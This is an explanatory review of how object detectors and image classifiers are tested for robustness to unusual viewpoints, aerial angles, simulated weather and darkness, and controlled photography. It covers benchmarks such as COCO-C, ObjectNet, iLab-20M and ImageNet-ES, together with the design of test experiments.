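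Accuracy fell further when objects were rescaled as well as rotated. For most of the networks, accuracy on these objects was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that recognizes 80% of rotated objects and 75% of rescaled ones should recognize about 60% of objects with both changes. Both changes happen at once when a drone climbs and its camera points down more steeply.

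The effect was much smaller in real photographs. Abbas and Deny also compared CO3D, a collection filmed by people walking around household objects, with ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Someone who walks around a chair films it from many horizontal angles but rarely from below or upside down, so CO3D probably leaves out the hardest views. It may still be closer to what a household robot sees.

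Deitke and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They rendered about 47,000 objects from 12 random directions each and tested several versions of CLIP, a classifier that matches images to text. The best version named 32.9% of the images correctly, but recognised 52.1% of the objects from at least one of the 12 directions. Deitke and colleagues treat the second figure as an estimate of accuracy on usual views, and the gap between the two figures as a sign that the models depend on those views. The estimate is rough, because 12 attempts raise the score even if angle makes no difference, and 12 random directions may not include a usual one.

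### People and networks on unusual poses

Some of these images might be too hard for anyone. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed 147 rendered images of 51 objects to 24 people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Each person and model chose between two names for the object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the timed trials, a flickering pattern replaced the image after 40 or 150 milliseconds (ms) to stop people from processing it further.

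| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

People with no time limit took about two seconds and made almost no errors, so the images contained enough information. When people saw an image for only 40 ms, they did about as badly as the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs the extra time to gather evidence or to send signals back and forth between its visual areas, whereas the classifiers process each image in a single pass.

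The selection of images exaggerates the classifiers' weakness. Nearly half of the rotated images were in the test because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had named correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, still well below people's nearly perfect score.

People who saw an image only briefly also made different mistakes from the classifiers. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people who saw it for 40 ms chose the right name. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade. The classifiers could recognize it from its surface pattern.

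### Vision-language models and changes of view

Gemini's result shows that a network can match people on these images, though the test does not show why it did so much better than the other networks. Its training data may have included more unusual views. The test required choosing between two names, which is much easier than finding an object in a busy scene and drawing a box around it.

Hou and colleagues included that harder task in their test of top-down images. They counted an answer as correct if the centre of the model's box lay inside the true box, a more lenient rule than an IoU of 0.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 69% of the images and GPT-4o on 15.5%. When the models had to succeed on all four quarter-turns of the same image, the rates fell to 36.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5% for GPT-4o.

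That fall alone is not evidence that rotation confused the models, because a model with an independent 69% chance on each copy would succeed on all four only about 23% of the time (0.69⁴). The test also had no matching ground-level pictures, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the overhead view. It does show that many vision-language models of that generation were poor at placing boxes in aerial pictures.

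Tests from 2026 have focused on reasoning about a change of view. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models detected that an object had turned in 87.8% of cases on average. When they had to compare the turn with 90°, they scored only 37.9%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and people scored 93.3%.

*4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify a scene after the camera had moved. When the viewpoint changed by at least 45°, none of 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) scored above 31%, while random guessing would score 25%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family did much better than smaller ones when the view stayed the same, but no better when it changed. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 75% on the changed views in its best setting, so not all current models have this weakness.

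A detector can find a car without estimating how far it has turned, so these results are only indirect evidence about detection. None of the three tests covers open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around whatever the user names.

### Real detectors on drones

The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that detectors score much lower on aerial pictures than on ground-level ones. Cascade R-CNN, for example, scores about half as high on the aerial dataset VisDrone as on COCO and PASCAL VOC. But the aerial pictures also contain much smaller objects and come from different cameras and places, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of angle.

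*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) comes closer. It introduces CODrone, a set of 10,004 drone pictures taken from three altitudes and at two camera angles, straight down (90°) and 30° below the horizontal. It reports scores for 22 detectors, all of which draw rotated boxes. The table shows two of them, with AP at an IoU of 0.5. The distances are calculated by trigonometry. For example, a camera 30 m up that points 30° below the horizontal is 30 / sin 30° = 60 m from the ground at the centre of its picture.

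| Camera angle | Altitude | Distance to centre | LSKNet | Rotated Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30 m | 60 m | 43.9 | 39.1 |
| 30° | 60 m | 120 m | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| 30° | 100 m | 200 m | 38.6 | 32.7 |
| 90° | 30 m | 30 m | 55.7 | 39.8 |
| 90° | 60 m | 60 m | 51.8 | 45.1 |
| 90° | 100 m | 100 m | 51.3 | 44.6 |

At the same altitude, detectors scored higher on the straight-down view than on the slanted view in 64 of 66 comparisons. Part of the reason is distance, because the slanted camera is twice as far from the centre of its view. It is fairer to compare the slanted view from 30 m with the straight-down view from 60 m, since both cameras are then 60 m from the centre. All 22 detectors still scored higher on the straight-down view, by about 2 to 9 points.

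This result can be reconciled with the idea that overhead views are hard, because the training pictures included all six combinations of altitude and angle, so no view was unfamiliar. The scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the view itself, and slanted pictures have their own drawbacks. Nearer objects hide those behind them, and objects towards the top of the picture are much farther away than those at the centre. The scores also average over 12 classes, from pedestrians to ships. The overhead advantage may not hold for people, because a standing person's full height isn't visible from above, while a car's full length is.

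### People who have fallen

A person seen from above looks larger lying down than standing. To the camera described earlier, someone 1.7 m tall standing 50 m directly below it is about 10 pixels across, but lying down she is 34 pixels long. Seen from the side, a fallen person is low and wide instead of tall and narrow, a shape that few training photographs of pedestrians contain.

The person a drone is searching for may also be lying still and partly covered. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested detectors for search drones on footage from 117 m up. YOLO11n, a small general-purpose detector, had a walking person among its 16 highest-scoring boxes in up to 92% of frames, but it rarely found a person in earth-coloured clothes who kept still. The clothing and lack of movement probably matter more here than the viewing angle, but both are likely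 in a real search.

*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a set of pictures for testing detectors used on farm vehicles. The team filmed people falling into the rows between fruit trees, and mannequins already lying there. The bounding boxes around them were wider than tall, and taller grass and weeds hid much more of the mannequins in the orange grove. These unusual poses make up only about one-seventeenth of the orange-grove data, so missing every one would raise a detector's overall miss rate by at most about six percentage points.

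## Simulated light, weather and camera angles

Day and night photographs usually differ in more than light, because the streets, the traffic and often the camera change too. Simulation lets a tester keep the scene fixed and change one condition. The tester can alter an existing photograph, or build a scene from 3D models and render it, which means computing the image a camera would record. Altering photographs takes less work and suits fog, blur and noise. But a photograph of the front of a car does not show its side, so tests of viewing angle usually need rendered scenes.

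### Altering a photograph

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, start with clear photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset in which people have already drawn boxes around the vehicles. To add fog, their software first estimates how far each pixel's surface is from the camera. It then calculates the share of the surface's light that gets through the fog,

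t = exp(−0.06 × s × d),

where d is the distance in metres and s is the fog intensity, from 0 to 1. In the usual recipe, the Koschmieder model, each new pixel is a mixture: t parts of the original colour and 1 − t parts of the fog's colour.

Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 50, the road behind it 100 and the fog 200. At a fog intensity of 0.5 and a distance of 20 m, t is 0.55, so the difference between car and road shrinks from 50 to about 27. At 60 m, t is 0.17, and the car has a brightness of 175 and the road 183, a difference of 8. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, this fog has a visibility of about 100 m.

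Li and colleagues run the detector on the foggy picture and score its detections against the original boxes, which still fit because nothing in the scene has moved. They can also darken the scene or add rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine levels.

### Rendering a scene

*The Power of Light* (2026) describes a program that renders pictures of eight industrial components in a virtual copy of a test factory in Germany. The pictures are for training detectors, but a tester could make test images in the same way.

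The program places the components, the ceiling lamps and a camera in the virtual factory. For each surface point that the camera can see, the rendering software then calculates the light travelling from that point to the camera:

light leaving the point = light it emits + the sum, over all incoming directions, of (incoming light × reflectance × cos θ).

Here reflectance is how strongly the surface reflects light from that direction towards the camera, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. For a lamp directly above a table, cos θ = 1. At 60° from the perpendicular, light of the same strength contributes half as much. The incoming light includes light reflected from walls, floors and machines, so the software has to trace it over several bounces.

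The program has the position of every component, so it generates the ground truth automatically. It discards pictures in which a target is more than half hidden. The experiments combined two camera positions (near the ceiling and level with the component), three lamp strengths and three backgrounds. Each of the 18 combinations has about 4,600 pictures. To test viewing angle, a tester would move the camera in small steps and keep everything else fixed. Alcorn and colleagues did much the same by rotating rendered school buses and fire trucks.

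### Corruption benchmarks for detectors

The standard test with altered photographs comes from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted a test that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for classifiers. They took the usual test images of PASCAL VOC, COCO and the street dataset Cityscapes and applied 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five severity levels. The results are Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, with 75 altered copies of every photograph. The corruptions fall into four groups:

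- noise (three types);
- blur, such as poor focus or camera movement;
- weather, meaning snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital damage, such as heavy JPEG compression.

Developers may not train on these 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector copes with unfamiliar damage.

Two numbers summarise the results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average score over all corruptions and severities, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) compares it with the score on clean images:

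mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P is the AP score for corruption c at severity s. Suppose a detector has an AP of 40 on clean images and is tested on only two corruptions, fog and noise. In fog it scores 36, 34, 31, 28 and 25, an average of 30.8. With noise it scores 30, 24, 17, 10 and 4, an average of 17. The mPC is (30.8 + 17) / 2 = 23.9 and the rPC is 23.9 / 40, or about 60%. The detector keeps 77% of its clean score in fog but only 43% with noise, a large difference that the rPC does not show.

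Michaelis and colleagues report these results for two detectors:

| Detector and test set | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, COCO-C | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

A high rPC can also come from a poor clean score. Michaelis and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN on photographs repainted with the textures of paintings, and another on a mixture of repainted and ordinary photographs. On Pascal-C, the model trained only on repainted photographs had a higher rPC, 73.5% against 69.9%. But the model trained on the mixture had a higher AP on both corrupted images (56.2 against 50.0) and clean ones (80.4 against 68.0), so it was the better detector.

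### What a severity level means

The same severity level can damage an image by different amounts, depending on the corruption and the software that applies it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied 59 functions from three earlier collections to COCO images and measured how much each level changed the picture. One of their measures, LPIPS, estimates the visible difference between two images and is 0 when they are identical. Two of the collections include a function named "Gaussian blur", but at severity 3 one has an LPIPS of 0.40 and the other 0.16. A higher level sometimes changes the image less. For example, one change of colour saturation has an LPIPS of 0.19 at level 2 and 0.08 at level 3.

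Comparing two detectors on the same corrupted images is therefore fair, but a detector that loses more AP to level-3 snow than to level-3 blur is not necessarily more sensitive to snow.

Becker and colleagues also classify each type of damage by its main cause and its main visible effect. The cause can be the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing or the data transfer. Blur, for example, can come from poor focus, movement during the exposure or software that smooths the picture too much. These kinds of blur look similar, but a detector that works well on one may fail on another, and they require different remedies.

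### Raising the intensity until the detector fails

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) measures how much of an effect, such as fog, a detector can tolerate, which tests at five fixed levels do not show. The method increases the effect in steps of 2.5% until the detector gives a different class name or moves the box too far. The intensity at that point is the image's first failure coefficient, which is 1 if the output never changes. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all images.

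They tested four detectors on 100 photographs under seven simulated conditions. The table shows four of the conditions and the average over all seven.

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Sun flare | Darkness | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv11s | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Detectron2 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

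Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes unsafe to rely on above 70% fog. This limit is too generous because it is an average, and the detector can fail on some images below it. For example, if three images fail at 30%, 80% and 100% fog, the average is 70%. Pettersen and Zhu do recommend considering the spread as well as the average.

The method has other weaknesses. It compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image instead of with the ground truth, so a mistake that never changes does not count as a failure. It also follows only the best-recognised object in each picture, so a detector could miss all the other pedestrians and still pass. A detector that fails at one step may also recover at a later one. In simulated snow, the detectors' average confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then gradually recovered. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to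 the snow software, which may also explain the low snow scores.

Li and colleagues avoid the first two problems by setting a fixed requirement and scoring all the labelled vehicles above a minimum size. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses).

A detector passes under a given combination of weather and darkness if its F1 is at least 0.65. On clear images, YOLO11s scored 0.782 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. With medium fog and maximum darkness, YOLO11s fell to 0.643 and failed, while RT-DETR-L scored 0.667 and passed. YOLO11s was still the safer choice overall, since it passed in 3,007 of 4,201 conditions, compared with 489 for RT-DETR-L.

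Three conditions at nine levels each give 729 combinations. To save time, Li and colleagues use a statistical model to predict the untested scores and choose the most informative combination to test next. The method used about 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it then misjudged at most 5% of the combinations that really passed and at most 5% of those that really failed.

A search can also look for the smallest change that causes an error. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) searches for small patches of altered colour that make a robot's screw detector fail.

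### Open-vocabulary detectors and easy test images

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on images altered with pixelation, motion blur and the shimmer of hot air. The paper's robustness score is the share of its score on clean images that a detector keeps on the altered ones, like rPC for a single corruption.

On pixelated COCO images, the largest version of the detector GLEE kept about 84% of its mAP, while one large version of YOLO-World kept 22%. Most of the difference seems to come from the backbone, the part of the network that first processes the image. Detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness, even when their other parts and training data differed. The text prompt did little to make up for a damaged image.

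Measured robustness also depended on the test images. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets, detectors kept around 60% of their score under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. Pathak and colleagues warn that this gives a false impression of robustness, because ODinW-13 is easy. Only about 10% of its objects are very small, compared with 42% in COCO, and half of its images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. A developer who tested only on ODinW-13 could badly overestimate how well a detector would find distant pedestrians in a blurred street scene.

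### Advantages and limits of simulation

In an altered photograph, every pedestrian keeps the same position, size and clothing, so any change in the detector's output comes from the alteration. Mahin and colleagues' comparison of day and night lacked this control. Simulation also provides conditions that are hard to photograph, such as fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog, has only 101 images.

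Inherited labels save work, and they include objects that human annotators could not have seen in a real night picture. But they can be wrong. Elastic transform, one of the 15 standard corruptions, warps the image without moving the boxes, so a correct detection can count as an error. Labels can also mark objects that are no longer visible. At Li and colleagues' maximum fog intensity, less than 1% of the light from a car 80 m away reaches the camera, so a brightness difference of 50 shrinks to 0.4, less than one step in an ordinary image file. The test still counts the car as a miss. That is reasonable for testing whether a vehicle can drive safely, but no amount of training would help the detector find that car.

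Darkness is especially hard to simulate by altering a photograph. Dividing every pixel of a daytime picture by 100 doesn't add the noise of a real night picture. The shadows still come from the sun, and there are no headlamps, street lamps or reflections on a wet road. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime images from BDD100K, and its AP fell from 30.0 on other daytime images to 21.5 on night ones. This contradicts Pettersen and Zhu, who concluded that their detectors can work well at night after finding that darkening pictures hardly affected the results until the pictures were 90–95% dark.

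Rendering can include lamps and their reflections, but the simulated surfaces and lighting may be too simple. *The Power of Light* reports that detectors learned more from pictures lit by indirect light in the detailed virtual factory than from pictures with simple, direct light. Direct light produced bright highlights that hid surface texture. If the realism of the lighting affects training, it probably affects test scores too.

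### Does simulated robustness predict real robustness?

Early evidence from classifiers was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions. A classifier that is better on ordinary images is usually better on unfamiliar ones too, so they measured only the advantage beyond that, which they call effective robustness:

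ρ = accuracy on unfamiliar images − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score.

For example, if classifiers that score 80% on the ordinary test typically score 68% on a new set of photographs, one that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections helped in several cases but not all. However, their unaltered test sets included newly collected photographs, household objects in odd positions and neighbouring video frames. None isolated fog or night, so simulated fog might still predict the effect of real fog.

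For detectors, Michaelis and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, although their numbers support it only in part. Adding repainted images to the training raised Faster R-CNN's mPC on Cityscapes-C by 41%, from 12.2 to 17.2. In the same kind of experiment with real BDD100K photographs, AP rose from 21.5 to 22.5 at night, from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow and from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain. The gains were in the same direction but much smaller, at 1–5%. (The rain images were mild, and many showed only wet roads.)

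Their other evidence is weaker. Performance in the densest fog of Foggy Cityscapes rose from 18.7 to 26.2, but that fog is itself simulated. Training only on repainted images raised the rPC on Cityscapes-C from 33% to 52%, but the share of daytime AP that the detector kept on real night images fell slightly, from 71.7% to 70.0%.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison using segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. It tests models trained on Cityscapes on both corrupted Cityscapes images and real photographs from ACDC, taken in bad weather and at night. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

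| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute overall, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the argument, again for segmentation. But the correlations of 0.76 and 0.87 do not correct for the effect that concerned Taori and colleagues, so they may exist partly because better models do better on everything. The poor result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter instead of darker. A good score on the standard corruptions is therefore very weak evidence about night driving.

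Pathak and colleagues offer some support from detectors' internal descriptions of images. In GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, the descriptions of overcast BDD100K images separated from those of clear ones, much as they did for simulated hot-air shimmer. The descriptions of rainy and snowy images hardly separated from those of clear ones, as with simulated motion blur. They also used their findings on synthetic noise to design a small addition to the detectors that made them more robust on real driving, face and drone images. Such findings can guide developers, but similar internal descriptions do not guarantee similar miss rates.

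Simulation is useful for finding likely weaknesses and for comparing detectors under the same alteration, but it is much less reliable for predicting how many pedestrians a detector will miss on a real night. Li and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold in natural weather on a new route. A stronger test would adapt the tripod experiment described earlier to check whether the detector misses the same objects in digitally darkened daylight pictures as in real night pictures of the same scene.

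## Photographing chosen objects under chosen conditions

A tester who needs a firmer answer than simulation can give has to take real photographs. In a staged collection, the tester chooses the objects and sets the light and camera position in advance, as in a laboratory experiment. The work has five steps:

1. List the factors that might matter, such as light level, camera direction and distance.
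2. Fix a few levels for each factor. Light might be 10 lux (a lit street) and 5,000 lux (a cloudy day), where lux measures the light falling on a surface.
3. Vary the factors independently, so that every object appears at every level of each factor.
4. Record the settings with each image.
5. Keep the images out of training.

Testers can save work by leaving the object and camera in place until they have photographed it at every light level. A box drawn on the brightest picture then also fits the darker ones, even those in which an annotator could not see the object.

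### Confounds

A confound is an unwanted difference that changes together with the factor under test. Suppose a detector misses a red car in 10% of pictures and a grey car in 30%, whatever the light. If the tester photographs the red car only by day and the grey car only at night, the miss rate is 10% by day and 30% at night. Darkness seems to triple the misses, although it has no effect. If the tester photographs both cars equally often by day and at night, the miss rate is 20% in both conditions.

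The Toybox videos, used earlier to compare training on more toys with training on more views, have this kind of confound. Wang and colleagues controlled how each toy turned but recorded at various times of day, so the lighting differs from toy to toy. If a network does worse on one toy than on another, the cause could be the toy or the light.

Automatic exposure can also add a confound. It usually keeps the shutter open longer in the dark, so night pictures may have more motion blur as well as less light. Testers should fix the camera settings if they want to isolate the effect of light, but if they want to know how the whole system performs, they should leave automatic exposure on and record the settings used for each picture.

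### Testing every combination, or only every pair

Suppose a tester chooses 5 light levels, 8 azimuths, 3 elevations and 4 distances. A full factorial design, which includes every combination, has 5 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 480 conditions. A reliable miss rate can require roughly 300 images per condition, or 144,000 images for a single class. At one minute per image, a photographer would need 2,400 hours.

A pairwise design needs far fewer combinations. It includes every pair of levels from any two factors, such as "dusk and seen from behind" or "dusk and 50 m away", but not every combination of three or four. Here it needs at least 40, because 8 azimuths and 5 light levels make 40 pairs.

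Forty photographs per object are also enough, one for each combination of azimuth and light level. If the levels of each factor are numbered from 0, the distance is the remainder when the sum of the azimuth and light numbers is divided by 4. The elevation is the remainder when the azimuth number plus twice the light number is divided by 3. Azimuth 6 at light level 3, for example, gets distance 1 and elevation 0. The collection shrinks to 12,000 images, and each light level still has 2,400. Each light level also appears with each distance twice per object, so distance is not confounded with light.

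Engineers call such a list a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which nine tests cover every pair of levels from different factors when two factors have three levels each and two have two levels each. It also names programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

The smaller set of tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Light, azimuth and distance have 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 combinations, and the 40 tests include only a quarter of them. If a detector misses cars only when they are far away, at dusk and seen from behind, the tests will probably not reveal it. When a detector does perform badly on one of the 40 combinations, the tester has to take more pictures to find out which of its six pairs of conditions caused the problem. *Requirements-driven Test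 Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges that covering arrays can miss faults with many causes, and notes that testers typically combine them with other methods, such as random sampling.

How the tester defines the factors affects what a pairwise design can find, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. In the car example, the tester could merge azimuth and elevation into one factor, "view", with 24 levels. Covering every pair of view and light then takes 24 × 5 = 120 combinations, three times as many as before, but these include every combination of azimuth, elevation and light. This is a sensible compromise if the tester suspects that those three factors act together.

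There is little direct evidence about how well such designs work for detectors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combination coverage to select test sets that stress models, but they demonstrated this on handwritten digits.

### Toy vehicles on a turntable

Automated equipment makes a full factorial design practical. Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, describe a collection now known as iLab-20M. They placed toy vehicles on a turntable that moved in steps of 45° under an arch of 11 cameras. Four lamps gave five lighting conditions, one for each lamp alone and one for all four together. Each camera used three focus settings. They therefore took 1,320 pictures of each toy on each background (8 turntable positions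 × 11 cameras × 5 lighting conditions × 3 focus settings). They turned off automatic exposure, focus and white balance so that the cameras could not compensate for the changes in light.

The finished collection has 704 toys in 15 categories and almost 22 million images, according to *Pose Augmentation* (2020). It was the largest of the controlled collections compared in *CURE-OR* (2018), and several of the other large ones varied only the camera position, the rotation or the lighting.

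This design still left a confound because the printed satellite backgrounds matched the toys, with cars on roads and boats on water. A network could therefore recognise a boat partly by the water.

Lighting could reveal an object's category in the same way. Borji and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's internal features, and it identified which lamps were on with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 77% for the turntable position and 62% for the camera. If every boat in a training set had been lit from the left, a network could have learned to identify boats by the lighting.

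### ObjectNet: household objects in random poses

Toys on a turntable look very different from objects in a home. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to photograph their own belongings at home, but told them how to place each object.

A worker chose an available object from a list of ten. The instructions named the object but usually showed no picture, to avoid steering workers towards a typical example. An animation on the worker's phone then showed a box turning into the required position, with its sides labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair. The worker took the object to the required room, lined it up with an outline of the box on the screen and photographed it. This took about a minute and a half, and workers earned about $10 an hour.

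A program chose the conditions at random from 4 kinds of room, 3 viewpoints (from above, at 45° and from the side) and 50 rotations. These make 600 combinations, but the average class has only about 160 images, so most combinations are missing for any one class. Random choice still keeps the factors independent on average. The control was loose, because workers could match a rotation only to within about 20° and some objects are hard to balance on a corner.

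Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and rejected about 48% of the images. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. 20% came from places where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and about 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some images had more than one problem. The final set has 50,000 images in 313 classes.

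The paper calls the models it tested "object detectors", but they were classifiers. It tested six, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. In a small trial, seven annotators could name the objects in about 95% of cases.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the conditions they varied. For each class, they ranked the rooms, viewpoints and rotations by the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-152, then averaged the ranked results over the classes. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for both rooms and viewpoints, and by about 20 for rotations.

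This ranking exaggerates the differences, because chance alone makes some room look best for each class. If a class had 40 images from each of the four rooms, and the classifier's true accuracy were 29% in all of them, the best room would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. The published gap for rooms is therefore weak evidence that rooms affect accuracy. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on the ranking.

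ObjectNet's licence forbids training or adjusting a model on its images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which helps researchers find copies that have ended up in a training set. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to test how much training on ObjectNet would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 8 ObjectNet images per class, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 images per class, it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points.

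ObjectNet did not control lighting, and Barbu and colleagues left that for future versions. It also excludes people, for privacy, and objects too large to move. Results on ObjectNet can therefore suggest that unusual angles and settings cause errors, but they cannot show how often a detector misses pedestrians at dusk.

### How much of the drop came from clutter

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) found that cropping ObjectNet's cluttered scenes to the named object raised the classifiers' accuracy by 20 to 30 points. However, the original code was not available, and Borji's own code scored lower than the published figures on the full scenes. Compared with those published figures, the gain from cropping was only 10 to 15 points. Clutter probably accounts for at least a quarter of the original drop, and perhaps for more than half.

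Some of the remaining errors come from the pictures themselves. Borji found wrong labels, objects largely covered by the hand holding them, and a printer that was hard to recognise in dim light. The collection has no record of the light level, so a tester has to inspect the pictures to find the dim ones.

Real detectors also do much worse on these images. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet pictures from 29 matching classes:

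| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on ObjectNet | AP on COCO, large objects | AP on ObjectNet, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet | 51.2 | 23.9 | 64.8 | 24.7 |
| DetectoRS | 49.1 | 20.3 | 65.2 | 21.8 |

Almost all the ObjectNet objects are large in the picture, which should have made them easier to find. A comparison limited to large objects is therefore fairer, and it shows an even bigger drop.

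The labels probably make that drop look larger than it is. Only one object in each picture has a box, so ordinary scoring counts a correct detection of any other object as false. Where several chairs stood together, Borji tried to draw one box around the group, and a detector that boxed each chair separately could fail to match it. Some class names also don't match exactly, so a briefcase had to count as a suitcase and a coffee table as a dining table. Unusual poses and settings may well explain much of the drop, but these scores cannot show how much.

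### ImageNet-ES: photographing a screen in a dark room

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) controlled light and camera settings instead of pose. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures one at a time on a large screen in a blacked-out room and photographed the screen with a Canon camera. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off.

For 1,000 of the pictures, the camera used 27 manual settings, combining three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures. The slowest shutter speed and widest aperture let in about 2,560 times as much light as the fastest and narrowest. For the other 1,000 pictures, the camera used four values of each, or 64 settings. It also took five photographs of every picture with automatic exposure in each lighting condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. Every original picture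 appears under every setting in its half of the collection, so the choice of picture cannot confound comparisons between those settings.

Baek and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the 1,000 pictures with 27 settings. In the table, "best setting" means the manual setting that gave the highest accuracy.

| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
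|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 scored 48 points lower with automatic exposure than with the best setting. Even EfficientNet-B0, a small network, did better with its best setting than SwinV2-B did with automatic exposure. DINOv2-g, which has over a billion parameters, scored only about 10 points lower with automatic exposure than with its best setting, so large modern networks can tolerate much more variation.

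Baek and colleagues explain that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which may not suit a network. The set-up may exaggerate the problem, because a glowing screen in a dark room is a difficult scene for a camera's light meter.

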